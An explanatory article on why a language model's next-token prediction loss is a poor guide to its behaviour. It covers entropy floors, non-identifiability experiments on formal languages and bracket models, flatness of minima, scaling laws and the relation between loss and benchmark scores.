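# Why next-token prediction loss poorly predicts language model behaviour

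## What next-token loss measures, and what it could be asked to predict

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Developers train it on trillions of words of existing writing, mostly from the web, adjusting it to give a higher probability to whatever came next. They track progress with a single number, the next-token loss, and plan large training runs around how it falls as models and datasets grow.

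A low loss means that a model predicts text well. Most people want to know something else about the model, such as whether it can fix a bug, whether it will comply with a dangerous request, or whether it is pursuing any goals. People disagree widely about what the loss implies for these questions, partly because they conflate them.

### From text to a number

The pieces of text are tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical model's vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. To get from single tokens to a whole text, take the probability of the first token, multiply it by the probability of the second given the first, and carry on to the end:

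$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is exactly the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. A model with the right next-token probabilities at every position therefore also has the right probability for every complete essay or proof.

Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so training works with their logarithms. The loss is the average of minus the log of the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gave to each token that actually came next:

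$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A token given probability 1 has a loss of 0. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 nats and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605, so the loss is high when the model nearly ruled out the token that occurred. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.25, the text has a probability of 0.0005 and a total loss of 7.60 nats, or 2.53 nats per token. The exponential of the loss per token, called perplexity, is 12.6, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens.

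This training needs no human labels because the text supplies both the inputs and the answers. In Raschka's example, a chunk of five tokens yields four predictions: the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. A mask inside the network stops each position from using later ones, so the computer can score all four predictions in one pass. In gradient descent, the computer calculates how the average loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of text. The model never generates text during this process. It always receives the real preceding text, whatever probabilities it gave to that text.

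### The floor and the excess

No model can bring the loss on real text down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. After "She ordered a cup of", either "tea" or "coffee" would be reasonable. Suppose that in the writing at hand "tea" follows 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that assigns exactly those odds has an expected loss of

$$-0.7\log 0.7-0.3\log 0.3=0.611\text{ nats},$$

and no other odds do better. A model that assigns 50/50 scores 0.693, which is 0.082 more than it had to be.

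| Odds assigned to tea/coffee | Expected loss (nats) | Excess over the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 86/14 | 0.695 | 0.085 |
| 99/1 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The two models in the middle rows differ in loss by 0.002 nats, but one hedges and the other is overconfident. If each sampled the next word from its own probabilities, the first would write "tea" 50% of the time and the second 86% of the time.

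The same split holds for any text. Write $p$ for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's:

$$-\mathbb{E}_p[\log q]=-\mathbb{E}_p[\log p]+\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log\frac{p}{q}\right]$$

The left side is the loss. The first term on the right is the entropy floor, which depends only on the text. The second is the KL divergence, the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. All these averages weight each context by how often it appears in the data, so a context that never appears contributes nothing to either term, however oddly the model would continue it.

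The floor also depends on how much preceding text the model can use. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes the split separately for each context length and treats the floor as falling along a power law as the context grows. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that, in many kinds of English text, models' estimates of the uncertainty about what comes next are still falling at 10,000 characters of context, or several pages.

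Nobody can measure the floor, which is the entropy of the text, directly. Counting how often each token follows each context is impractical because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore use the losses of trained models as upper bounds on the entropy. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) uses the same method and gets a value consistent with Claude Shannon's old estimate of about one bit per character of English. At three to four characters per token, that is between two and three nats per token. Better models could still lower this value, since it is only an upper bound.

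Another approach is to estimate the entropy by extrapolating the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes on images, video and mathematics. They found that the loss followed a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of model size or compute. They interpreted the constant as the entropy and the shrinking term as the KL divergence, on the stated assumption that an infinitely large network with unlimited data would model the source exactly. For 8 by 8 pixel images, the fit gave a clear constant, and models with a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of it. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate, even from the largest models of the time.

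So we can't tell from a loss of, say, 2.5 nats how much of it reflects the model's shortcomings. Comparing models is safer, because if two models use the same tokens on the same text, the floor cancels and the difference between their expected losses is exactly the difference between their KL divergences. But a small difference may still matter. When Henighan and colleagues fine-tuned their image generators to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had nearly flattened. They suggest that much of the meaning may lie in the last few bits. If that carries over to text, the size of an improvement in loss is a poor guide to its importance.

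### From predictor to writer

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The computer draws one of these at random according to their probabilities, say "all", adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of 0.77. Each prediction depends on the tokens already drawn, so within a few steps the model is continuing its own writing, which the training data never contained. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) therefore argues that prediction during training must be distinguished from prediction in this loop.

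The rule for drawing tokens is chosen after training. Always taking the most likely token gives repetitive text. Most systems adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, $\tau$, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, "all" in the example goes from 44% to 58% and "that" drops from 8% to 2%. Changing the temperature doesn't change the network or its loss. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that the familiar "assistant voice" comes partly from low temperatures and lengthy standing instructions, neither of which is a property of the model.

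A language model's behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning. A model that has only learned to predict text is a base model, and it treats an instruction as text to continue. Barolo compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small open model, Ministral-3-3B. The base version continued the instruction as if it were part of a document, while the tuned version answered it. The usual first step in fine-tuning a base model is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training on instructions paired with good responses. This step uses the same next-token loss on different text, although some recipes calculate the loss only on the response tokens. Reinforcement learning generally follows, and it raises the probability of outputs that score highly with people, another model or an automatic check. Lin stresses that both steps change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge,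 so two fine-tuned versions of one base model can behave quite differently.

A base model that fails to answer a question may still have the answer. Jurafsky and Martin describe a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and then adds "A:", as in a printed quiz. The most likely continuation is "Charles", followed by "Darwin". The base model already had the capability, meaning what a model can do when suitably prompted or trained. It differs from the assistant in disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when several responses are within its capability. On a web page, a bare question can be followed by an answer, a list of further questions or an insult, so a good predictor of web pages has to give each some probability. Test scores are usually meant to measure capability, while most worries about how a model will treat its users concern disposition.

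Today's leading systems get a great deal of training beyond plain prediction of web text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now include a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The team's own version, built at NVIDIA, runs for hundreds of billions of tokens on software repositories, build logs and a small share of records of AI agents at work. The open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) continue next-token training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of selected data, then move to supervised examples and reinforcement learning, aimed mainly at long tasks for agents. Singhal and colleagues found that measurements of a base model did not reliably track how good it would be after fine-tuning, so they judged their training recipes by first putting each candidate through a short, fixed run of fine-tuning.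 This is one team's experience with two models, and "base-model proxy metrics" may cover more than the loss, but the team had reason to want those metrics to work, since they would have saved it the extra fine-tuning.

### Five things that go by one name

When people argue about "next-token prediction" they may have any of five things in mind, and conclusions about one often fail for another.

A network's loss depends on the text it is measured on. How fast the loss falls with more training data can also depend largely on the text. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted this rate from two statistics of the text alone: how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token shrinks as context grows. Their predictions fit the results well for two network architectures, on a set of children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. These were small experiments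 in which data was the only bottleneck. Still, when different networks have similar loss curves, we can learn little from the curves about how the networks differ.

The training objective is the formula whose value gradient descent tries to reduce. It shapes the weights during training, but no part of the trained model needs to compute it afterwards. *Predictive Minds* (2023) describes a school of thought that starts from the premise that a trained model is distinct from the process that trained it and need not share that process's objective.

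The ideal minimiser is a hypothetical model that achieves the lowest possible loss by assigning the true probability to every continuation. Claims that begin "a perfect predictor of human text would have to..." are about this model. They apply to a real network only to the extent that the network approaches the ideal in the respect relevant to the claim.

The network that training produces depends on its architecture and on the finite amount of training it receives. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) divides the problem a model has to solve into the training task, the distribution of training text and the architecture, and argues that each influences the resulting model. Cagnetta and colleagues, for instance, expect their prediction to fail for shallow networks trained on the same text with the same loss formula, because such networks would be too slow to learn from long contexts.

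A language model's behaviour in use depends on the network, the prompt, the sampling rule, and any fine-tuning or tools. Lin describes systems that treat a model's output as a command, run a database query or a program, and put the result into the next prompt. Such a loop can work as a decision-making controller, even though each call to the model still returns next-token probabilities.

The slogan that these systems are "just autocomplete" draws a conclusion about behaviour in use from the training objective, and Lin classes it as a confusion of the two. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) accepts that a model optimised on next tokens is a next-token predictor, but objects to the word "just". The paper argues that the same reduction could make the model a mere number cruncher, a description that would leave out something true.

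### Four questions

"Loss predicts behaviour" can mean at least four things. It is quite consistent to accept some of them and reject the others.

1. Does the number forecast benchmark scores? This asks about the loss value and about capability, and experiment can settle it: train many models, measure the loss of each, and see whether the scores line up. A good fit would let developers plan. It would not explain why lower loss brings higher scores, or promise that the fit survives a change of training data.

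2. Does the objective imply particular skills or limits? Here no loss figure needs to enter. One reasons from the task and the text to what a good predictor must be able to do, or will tend to get wrong, and then looks. *Embers of Autoregression* argues in this way about weaknesses on simple tasks such as rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. It also finds it remarkable, given the training task, that models manage such ciphers at all.

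3. Does it fix behaviour on unfamiliar prompts? The loss counts contexts by how often they occur, so rare ones barely register and absent ones not at all. Two networks could agree on all the text that anyone measured and part ways elsewhere, which is a case of non-identifiability: the data and the loss cannot tell them apart. What a network does there depends on which solutions its architecture and training method favour.

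4. Does it fix goals? Lin separates competence at tasks from agency, which involves choosing actions for their expected effect on a goal and changing course when circumstances change. A model could be excellent at predicting what determined people write without being determined to do anything. The question also has two halves that are easy to merge, namely whether training on prediction gives a network the goal of predicting well, and whether it gives the network some other goal. The loss formula has no term for either, since it scores only the probabilities that come out.

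## Why models with equal loss can behave differently

Collecting more text from the same source doesn't remove non-identifiability. Two models can have the same expected next-token loss on text from that source and still complete certain prompts differently or respond differently to fine-tuning.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that theorists should study these differences. Earlier theorists mostly asked whether a network that fits its training examples also fits new examples from the same source. Language models usually do, because they train on so much text. Reizinger and colleagues therefore ask how models could still differ in the saturation regime, where the loss on both training text and new text has reached its lowest possible value.

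Nobody can say how close current models are to the entropy floor of web text, because that floor is unknown. But equal losses are even easier to reach above the floor, where two models can make different mistakes that add the same amount to the loss. The 50/50 and 86/14 models of tea and coffee, for example, had very nearly equal losses.

### Three forms of non-identifiability

Some prompts never occur in the text at all. The probability of a next token after a prompt is a ratio:

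$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{p(\text{prompt followed by next})}{p(\text{prompt})}$$

If a prompt has probability zero, the conditional probability of any continuation is 0/0. The data therefore define no correct answer, and the model's answer doesn't affect its expected loss. Reizinger and colleagues call this functional non-identifiability.

This argument may not strictly apply to the web, where almost any string could turn up somewhere. If every string has some probability, however tiny, only one set of next-token probabilities achieves the minimum loss. For this case, Reizinger and colleagues call a property of the true distribution $p$ ε-non-identifiable if some other distribution $q$ lacks it even though $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$. The loss is higher for $q$ than for $p$, but by at most ε, which can be too small to notice.

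Parameter non-identifiability means that different weights can compute exactly the same function. Two models that differ only in this way behave identically on every prompt, but further training can make them diverge. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with units that multiply an input by one weight, replace negative results with zero, and multiply by a second weight. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same output as weights of 10 and 0.1. Gradient descent updates the two versions differently because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. For the same error and a small step size, one update changes the output about 50 times as much in the second version ($10^2+0.1^2$ against $1^2+1^2$).

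### Prompts that break one rule

To test the first form, Reizinger and colleagues used an artificial language whose only strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, written $a^nb^n$. Two rules define it:

- R1: the string has as many a's as b's.
- R2: no a comes after a b.

The prompt "abaa" breaks R2, so no string in the language starts with it. A model could still satisfy R1 by adding "bb". When a model follows one rule after the prompt has broken the other, Reizinger and colleagues call it rule extrapolation.

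Researchers trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on strings of up to 256 letters. They then gave it every eight-letter prompt that could not begin a valid string. Across 20 training runs with different random seeds, an average of 43.7% of its completions had equal numbers of a's and b's.

They trained two more sets of models with an extra loss term on the completions of broken prompts. These completions had unequal counts for the "adversarial" models and equal counts for the "oracle" models. The extra term excluded the prompts, so the models never learned to produce them.

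| Training | Validation loss (nats) | Broken prompts completed with equal counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The losses are close but not identical, and the models with the lowest loss also extrapolate best, so this table alone leaves open the possibility that loss partly predicts extrapolation. A follow-up makes that much less likely. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on the same language. The Transformer had a slightly higher test loss than an LSTM, an older recurrent design (0.022 against 0.019), but it satisfied R1 on 66% of broken prompts, compared with 38% for the LSTM. These are the best values reached during training, which may be partly why 66% is so far above 43.7%.

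How impressive 43.7% is depends on the baseline. Reizinger and colleagues put chance at zero, the score of an untrained network. Mészáros and colleagues put it at 15.4%, the score of a model that picks every token with equal probability. An even better baseline is their linear model, which always ended the string immediately and scored 27.5%, because 69 of the 251 broken prompts already contain four of each letter. The Transformer clearly beats this baseline, but Mamba, a newer alternative to the Transformer, barely does, with a score of 30%.

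The ranking of architectures reversed on another language, in which b's come first and the number of a's must be even. The LSTM kept the number of a's even on all the broken prompts and the Transformer on only 7%, although their test losses were nearly equal (0.037 for the LSTM and 0.039 for the Transformer). The Transformer also kept the rule on only 16% of prompts that valid strings do begin with, but this varied a lot between runs. So models with nearly equal average loss can differ greatly in how well they follow a rule, even on familiar prompts. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Transformers struggle to track whether a count is odd or even.

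### How little a rare prompt costs

Formal languages make it easy to find impossible prompts. For real text the more relevant case is a prompt that is possible but rare. Suppose that a model's predictions are unchanged except on one token in ten million, where the loss is 5 nats higher. The average loss rises by

$$\frac{5}{10{,}000{,}000}=0.0000005\text{ nats}.$$

An extra 5 nats means that the probability of the correct token has fallen by a factor of about 148, for example from 90% to 0.6%. The model now gets those prompts wrong almost every time. A test set of a million tokens would have only about a 10% chance of containing one such prompt.

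Training can shape behaviour that is too rare to have a noticeable effect on the average loss. If one token in ten million involves a behaviour, a trillion tokens of training text contain 100,000 such tokens, and each one pushes the weights towards a better prediction. A model may learn a great deal from 100,000 examples, but you can't tell from the average loss whether it did.

Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American" and a third name, a model with this ability continues with a nationality. An earlier proof by Sang Michael Xie and others covered text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unobserved states and emit tokens. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a perfect predictor of such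 text gives the right answer once the prompt has enough examples.

Let $p$ be the distribution of that text, $S_n$ a series of $n$ solved examples, $x_{\text{test}}$ the new question and $y$ a possible answer. The correct answer is the most likely one under $p_{\text{prompt}}$, the distribution that generated the examples. The proposition is that for any $\varepsilon>0$, and for every sufficiently large $n$, there is a distribution $q_n$ with

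$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_n)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_y q_n(y\mid S_n,x_{\text{test}})\neq\arg\max_y p_{\text{prompt}}(y\mid x_{\text{test}}).$$

A model can get arbitrarily close to the ideal loss and still answer long in-context prompts incorrectly.

The proof builds such a model. Copy $p$ everywhere except on the answer to prompts in this format. There, take the probabilities of the two likeliest answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and replace them with

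$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}-\frac{\delta}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}+\frac{\delta}{2},$$

where $\delta$ is tiny. The runner-up now narrowly wins. The old favourite has lost at most about half its probability, so the change costs at most about $\log 2=0.693$ nats when such a prompt occurs. And such prompts hardly ever occur, because the text would have to put a separator in exactly the right place $n$ times. If the chance of that is at most $c$ each time, the total cost is at most about $0.693\,c^n$. With $c=0.5$ and 20 examples it is below a millionth of a nat for the whole sequence.

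The faulty distribution $q_n$ depends on $n$ and is only guaranteed to fail on prompts with $n$ examples. The proposition gives no guarantee for short prompts when ε is small, and it does not show whether gradient descent would reach $q_n$. It does rule out any proof that derives in-context learning from low loss alone.

### Same loss before fine-tuning, different results after it

The term "saturation regime" comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), in which Liu, Xie and colleagues studied how equal-loss models behave when developers adapt them to new tasks. They needed text with a known entropy floor, so they generated their own from a random grammar (3.196 nats), a hidden Markov model (3.758 nats), and the language model OPT restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens (1.865 nats). They worked with masked-word models, which predict a hidden word from the words on both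 sides of it, so the results carry over to next-token models only by analogy.

The tests included identifying which grammatical symbol had produced part of a sentence. In many of them, Liu and colleagues froze the network and trained a simple linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its internal activations. They found three ways to produce models with equal loss but different accuracy on these tests.

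One method was to keep training after the loss had levelled off, during which accuracy rose by another 1.6 percentage points on the grammar text and 4.0 on the hidden Markov text. Another was to use a larger network, which improved the linear probe by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 points on the three kinds of text among models with almost the same loss. The last was to change the training algorithm by adding an objective designed to worsen performance on the later tasks without changing the pretraining loss.

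Liu and colleagues also included a hypothetical model that needed no training. They could calculate the true probability of every word, so they imagined a network whose internal activations are those probabilities, as if it had looked them up in a table. The loss of this look-up-table model is exactly equal to the entropy floor, the lowest loss any model can achieve.

| Model, on the grammar text | Pretraining loss (nats) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
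|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the best loss but the worst accuracy. An ordinary network apparently computes some information about the grammar while making its predictions, and a linear classifier can extract this information from its activations. The look-up table contains only the final probabilities, from which a linear classifier can extract much less information about the grammar.

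These models differ in what someone can extract from them or train them to do, but not necessarily in what they write. Two networks that give identical probabilities to every text produce identical completions, even if their activations differ. Liu and colleagues' experiments are therefore evidence for parameter non-identifiability, and are much more relevant to fine-tuning than to how a base model responds to a strange prompt.

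### Flat minima

Liu and colleagues also looked for a measurable property that would explain the differences. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. It is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Liu and colleagues measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all the weights.

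They offer a mechanism by which training could prefer flat minima. Each gradient step uses a small random sample of text, so the gradients are noisy. In tasks where a model can get every training answer right, this noise dies out. In language modelling it never does, because the next word stays uncertain even for a perfect model. The weights keep jittering after the loss has reached its minimum, and the jitter is strongest in the directions where the landscape curves most. Liu and colleagues prove that, for small step sizes, the jitter adds up to a slow drift along the set of minima $\Gamma$ towards flatter ones:

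$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac14\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\nabla^2L(\theta)\right]$$

Here $\nabla_\Gamma$ is the gradient restricted to directions that stay within $\Gamma$. Researchers call a preference like this an implicit bias because the loss formula doesn't include it.

The measurements agree with the theory. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a Hessian trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Among models of different sizes with almost equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. Liu and colleagues also prove that, for a toy language of matching brackets, the flattest solution works by counting brackets, a method that transfers to a new task. Sharper solutions can fit the same data using random features that don't transfer.

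There are reasons for doubt. The theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent starting from an exact minimum, but the Transformers in the experiments used AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients. Flatness also depends on how the weights represent a function. In the two-weight example above, under a squared-error loss, the version with weights 10 and 0.1 has about 50 times the total curvature of the version with weights 1 and 1, although both compute the same function. Real training also has to trade flatness against loss. According to *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), noisier training tends to find wider basins and quieter training tends to find deeper ones. The equal-loss comparison that favours flatness may therefore seldom arise in practice.

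The best recent test is *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), which fine-tuned models from the Qwen3 and Llama families on four customer tasks at the company Baseten. Among runs with matched validation loss, flatness did not reliably predict task quality. Muon, a newer alternative to the AdamW optimizer, reached flatter minima and preserved more of the models' general ability to follow instructions, but task quality was no different. Liu and colleagues measured flatness before fine-tuning, so these results don't refute their findings but do make flatness look like a weak general explanation of why equal-loss models differ.

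### Which solutions ordinary training favours

Much of the evidence so far comes from models that someone built to misbehave. The adversarial networks were trained with an extra loss term, and the proof about in-context learning uses a faulty distribution constructed by hand. These examples show which behaviours are possible at a given loss, but not which ones ordinary training produces. That depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some solutions rather than others.

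Models with similar output distributions can differ internally much more than normally trained models typically do. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with a small KL divergence between them whose internal representations are related in a complicated, non-linear way. In contrast, *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) compares GPT-type models trained independently on the same data and finds that a linear transformation maps one model's representations closely onto the other's.

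Models trained in the normal way can also score alike but behave differently. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to say whether strings of brackets were valid. Every training example satisfied both of two rules or neither. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other required proper nesting. The string ")(" satisfies only the first. All 270 models scored at least 99% on held-out examples that, like the training data, satisfied both rules or neither. On strings like ")(", most models fell into distinct groups, including one that applied the counting rule and another that applied the nesting rule.

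A third group of models classified unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. That shortcut would have failed on the familiar data, where these models did well. Li and colleagues think the models picked up the shortcut early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings.

These models were classifiers, but Li and colleagues found the same kind of split in 79 next-token models that turned statements into questions. For "My unicorn that can wait will move the dogs", the correct question starts with "Will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, while a rule of moving the first auxiliary gives "Can". The training sentences fitted both rules, and nobody deliberately trained the models to prefer either one. All 79 models handled familiar sentences perfectly, but on new ones they split into two groups, one following the grammar and the other following word order.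 Li and colleagues matched the models on accuracy rather than on loss, so their losses may still have differed.

Training may favour the simplest rule that fits the data. Mészáros and colleagues propose an ideal version of this preference, in which each explanation of the data gets a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that expresses it. No computer can calculate these weights exactly, but the Transformer's progress on $a^nb^n$ was consistent with them. It first learned to put a's before b's, which is easier, and only later learned to match the counts.

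Among the bracket models, networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting, depending on the settings and the random seed. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each step and is supposed to encourage simplicity. It pushed one- and three-layer networks towards counting but two-layer networks towards nesting, so which rule counts as simpler apparently depends on the network.

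Training data can also determine how a model responds to a kind of prompt that the data don't contain. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small Transformers on a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule, and hid the output for one of the possible inputs. A two-layer network could still infer the missing output, because a wrong value would have caused errors in later steps that the network was trained to predict. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), models trained on short examples of one task could handle longer ones if they were trained at the same time on long examples of a related task. So even when a kind of prompt is missing from the data, one has to check whether the data constrain the response indirectly.

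Developers also choose an optimizer, the formula that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that this choice affects what kind of solution a network finds as well as how quickly it gets there. *Nexus* (2026) reports an optimizer that gives nearly the same pretraining loss as standard ones and better results on later tasks, but the training data are private, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

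Zhao, Wertheimer and Sharma (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, found little sign of a penalty for switching optimizers between pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained models of 1.2 billion parameters with different mixtures of AdamW and Muon, then varied the mixture again during fine-tuning. Switching should have hurt if each optimizer left the weights in a state that only the same optimizer could build on. Keeping the same optimizer sometimes reduced forgetting, but it didn't improve the final benchmark scores.

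Larger models may vary less. Li and colleagues expect scale to reduce the influence of random variation without removing it, and *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that even models with architectures as different as Mamba and Llama get similar losses on many downstream tests when they reach similar loss on the same pretraining data. But those losses are averages over standard tests. The bracket models also agreed on the standard test, and differed only on strings that Li and colleagues wrote so that the two rules would give different answers. Nobody has a list of the rules that are consistent with a large model's web training text, so it is much harder to know which prompts to try.

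## How well the loss forecasts capabilities

Models with equal loss can differ a lot on prompts designed to expose the difference, but they are usually much more alike on ordinary benchmarks. Developers rely on this similarity when they plan a large training run. They train small models, extrapolate the loss to a bigger one, and then estimate what a model with that loss could do. The loss predictions are considerably more accurate than the estimates of abilities.

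### Predicting the loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts next-token loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The most widely used version, which Hoffmann and others popularised in 2022, is

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other five constants to a set of training runs. $E$ is an estimate of the entropy floor. The other two terms are the extra loss from finite model size and finite data.

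Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the formula to models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They got $E=1.35$, $A=205$, $B=16{,}597$, $\alpha=0.283$ and $\beta=0.435$. For 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, this gives

$$1.35+0.672+0.685=2.707.$$

Doubling the text would lower the predicted loss by 0.178, and doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.120. Either change doubles the computation, which is roughly proportional to $N\times D$, so in this example more text is the better buy. The best split for a given amount of compute $C$ is the one where neither change is better than the other, which happens when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}=\beta B/D^{\beta}$. If a developer always chooses that split, the loss above $E$ shrinks as

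$$L-E\;\propto\;C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}.$$

With these constants the exponent is about −0.17, so ten times as much compute removes about a third of the remaining excess.

The constants are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for $E$ runs from 1.0 to 1.6, too wide to be very useful for estimating the entropy floor. Researchers have also drawn conflicting conclusions from similar experiments. In 2020 Kaplan and others concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than data, and as a result several early models were trained on too little text. Hoffmann and others later concluded that the two should grow at the same rate.

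Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame much of this unreliability on poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. For each size they tried many combinations of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. With 4 or 16 combinations per size, they could not fit a law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The smooth curve therefore describes well-tuned models, and a badly tuned model can have a much higher loss than the curve predicts.

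Even a careful extrapolation of the loss can be too imprecise to choose between two good training recipes, though accurate enough to plan a budget. Qin and colleagues refitted an extended version of their formula, which also covers repeated and paraphrased text, using only their models with 14 and 30 million parameters. When they used it to predict the losses of models with 60 to 600 million parameters, the typical error was about 8%, or roughly 0.2 at a loss of 2.7.

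### From loss to benchmarks

The best evidence that loss predicts performance comes from *LLMs on the Line*, which analyses more than 6,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of models at different stages of training. For each training configuration, the researchers compared a model's loss on general text with its loss on nine benchmarks covering common sense, school science and other subjects. The relation usually followed a shifted power law:

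$$L_{\text{test}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{val}}-E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{test}}$$

$L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on held-out general text and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the loss on the benchmark. The two $E$ terms are the lowest values each loss could reach for models trained on this data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve.

To find out what determines the curve, the researchers changed one ingredient at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve. Changing the pretraining data moved it substantially. Even removing duplicate documents from one dataset, The Pile, shifted it slightly. Changing the model's size, context length or optimizer settings made little or no difference, and changing the tokenizer or architecture usually made only a small one. Tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths, so the researchers compared loss in bits per byte of text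 instead of per token. A few models published by another group deviated from the curves. The suggested explanation, which nobody tested, is that those models shared weights between their input and output layers.

Lourie and colleagues call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence. They mean that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if they were trained on the same data. They assume this without testing it independently, so they compare architectures on pretraining loss and expect the one with the lower loss to be more capable.

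*LLMs on the Line* uses "downstream performance" to mean the loss on the correct answer, and this loss can fall without the model answering more questions correctly. The Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, yet their loss on the correct answers followed the power law as well as it did elsewhere.

The range of architectures is also limited. Llama and Mamba handle context very differently, but both use all their weights for every token and apply each layer once. The study includes no sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token, or looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly. None of the nine benchmarks required a model to write out a chain of reasoning. If running a layer several times helps more with multi-step problems than with ordinary text, a looped model could reason better than a dense model with the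 same loss, and these experiments would not have detected it.

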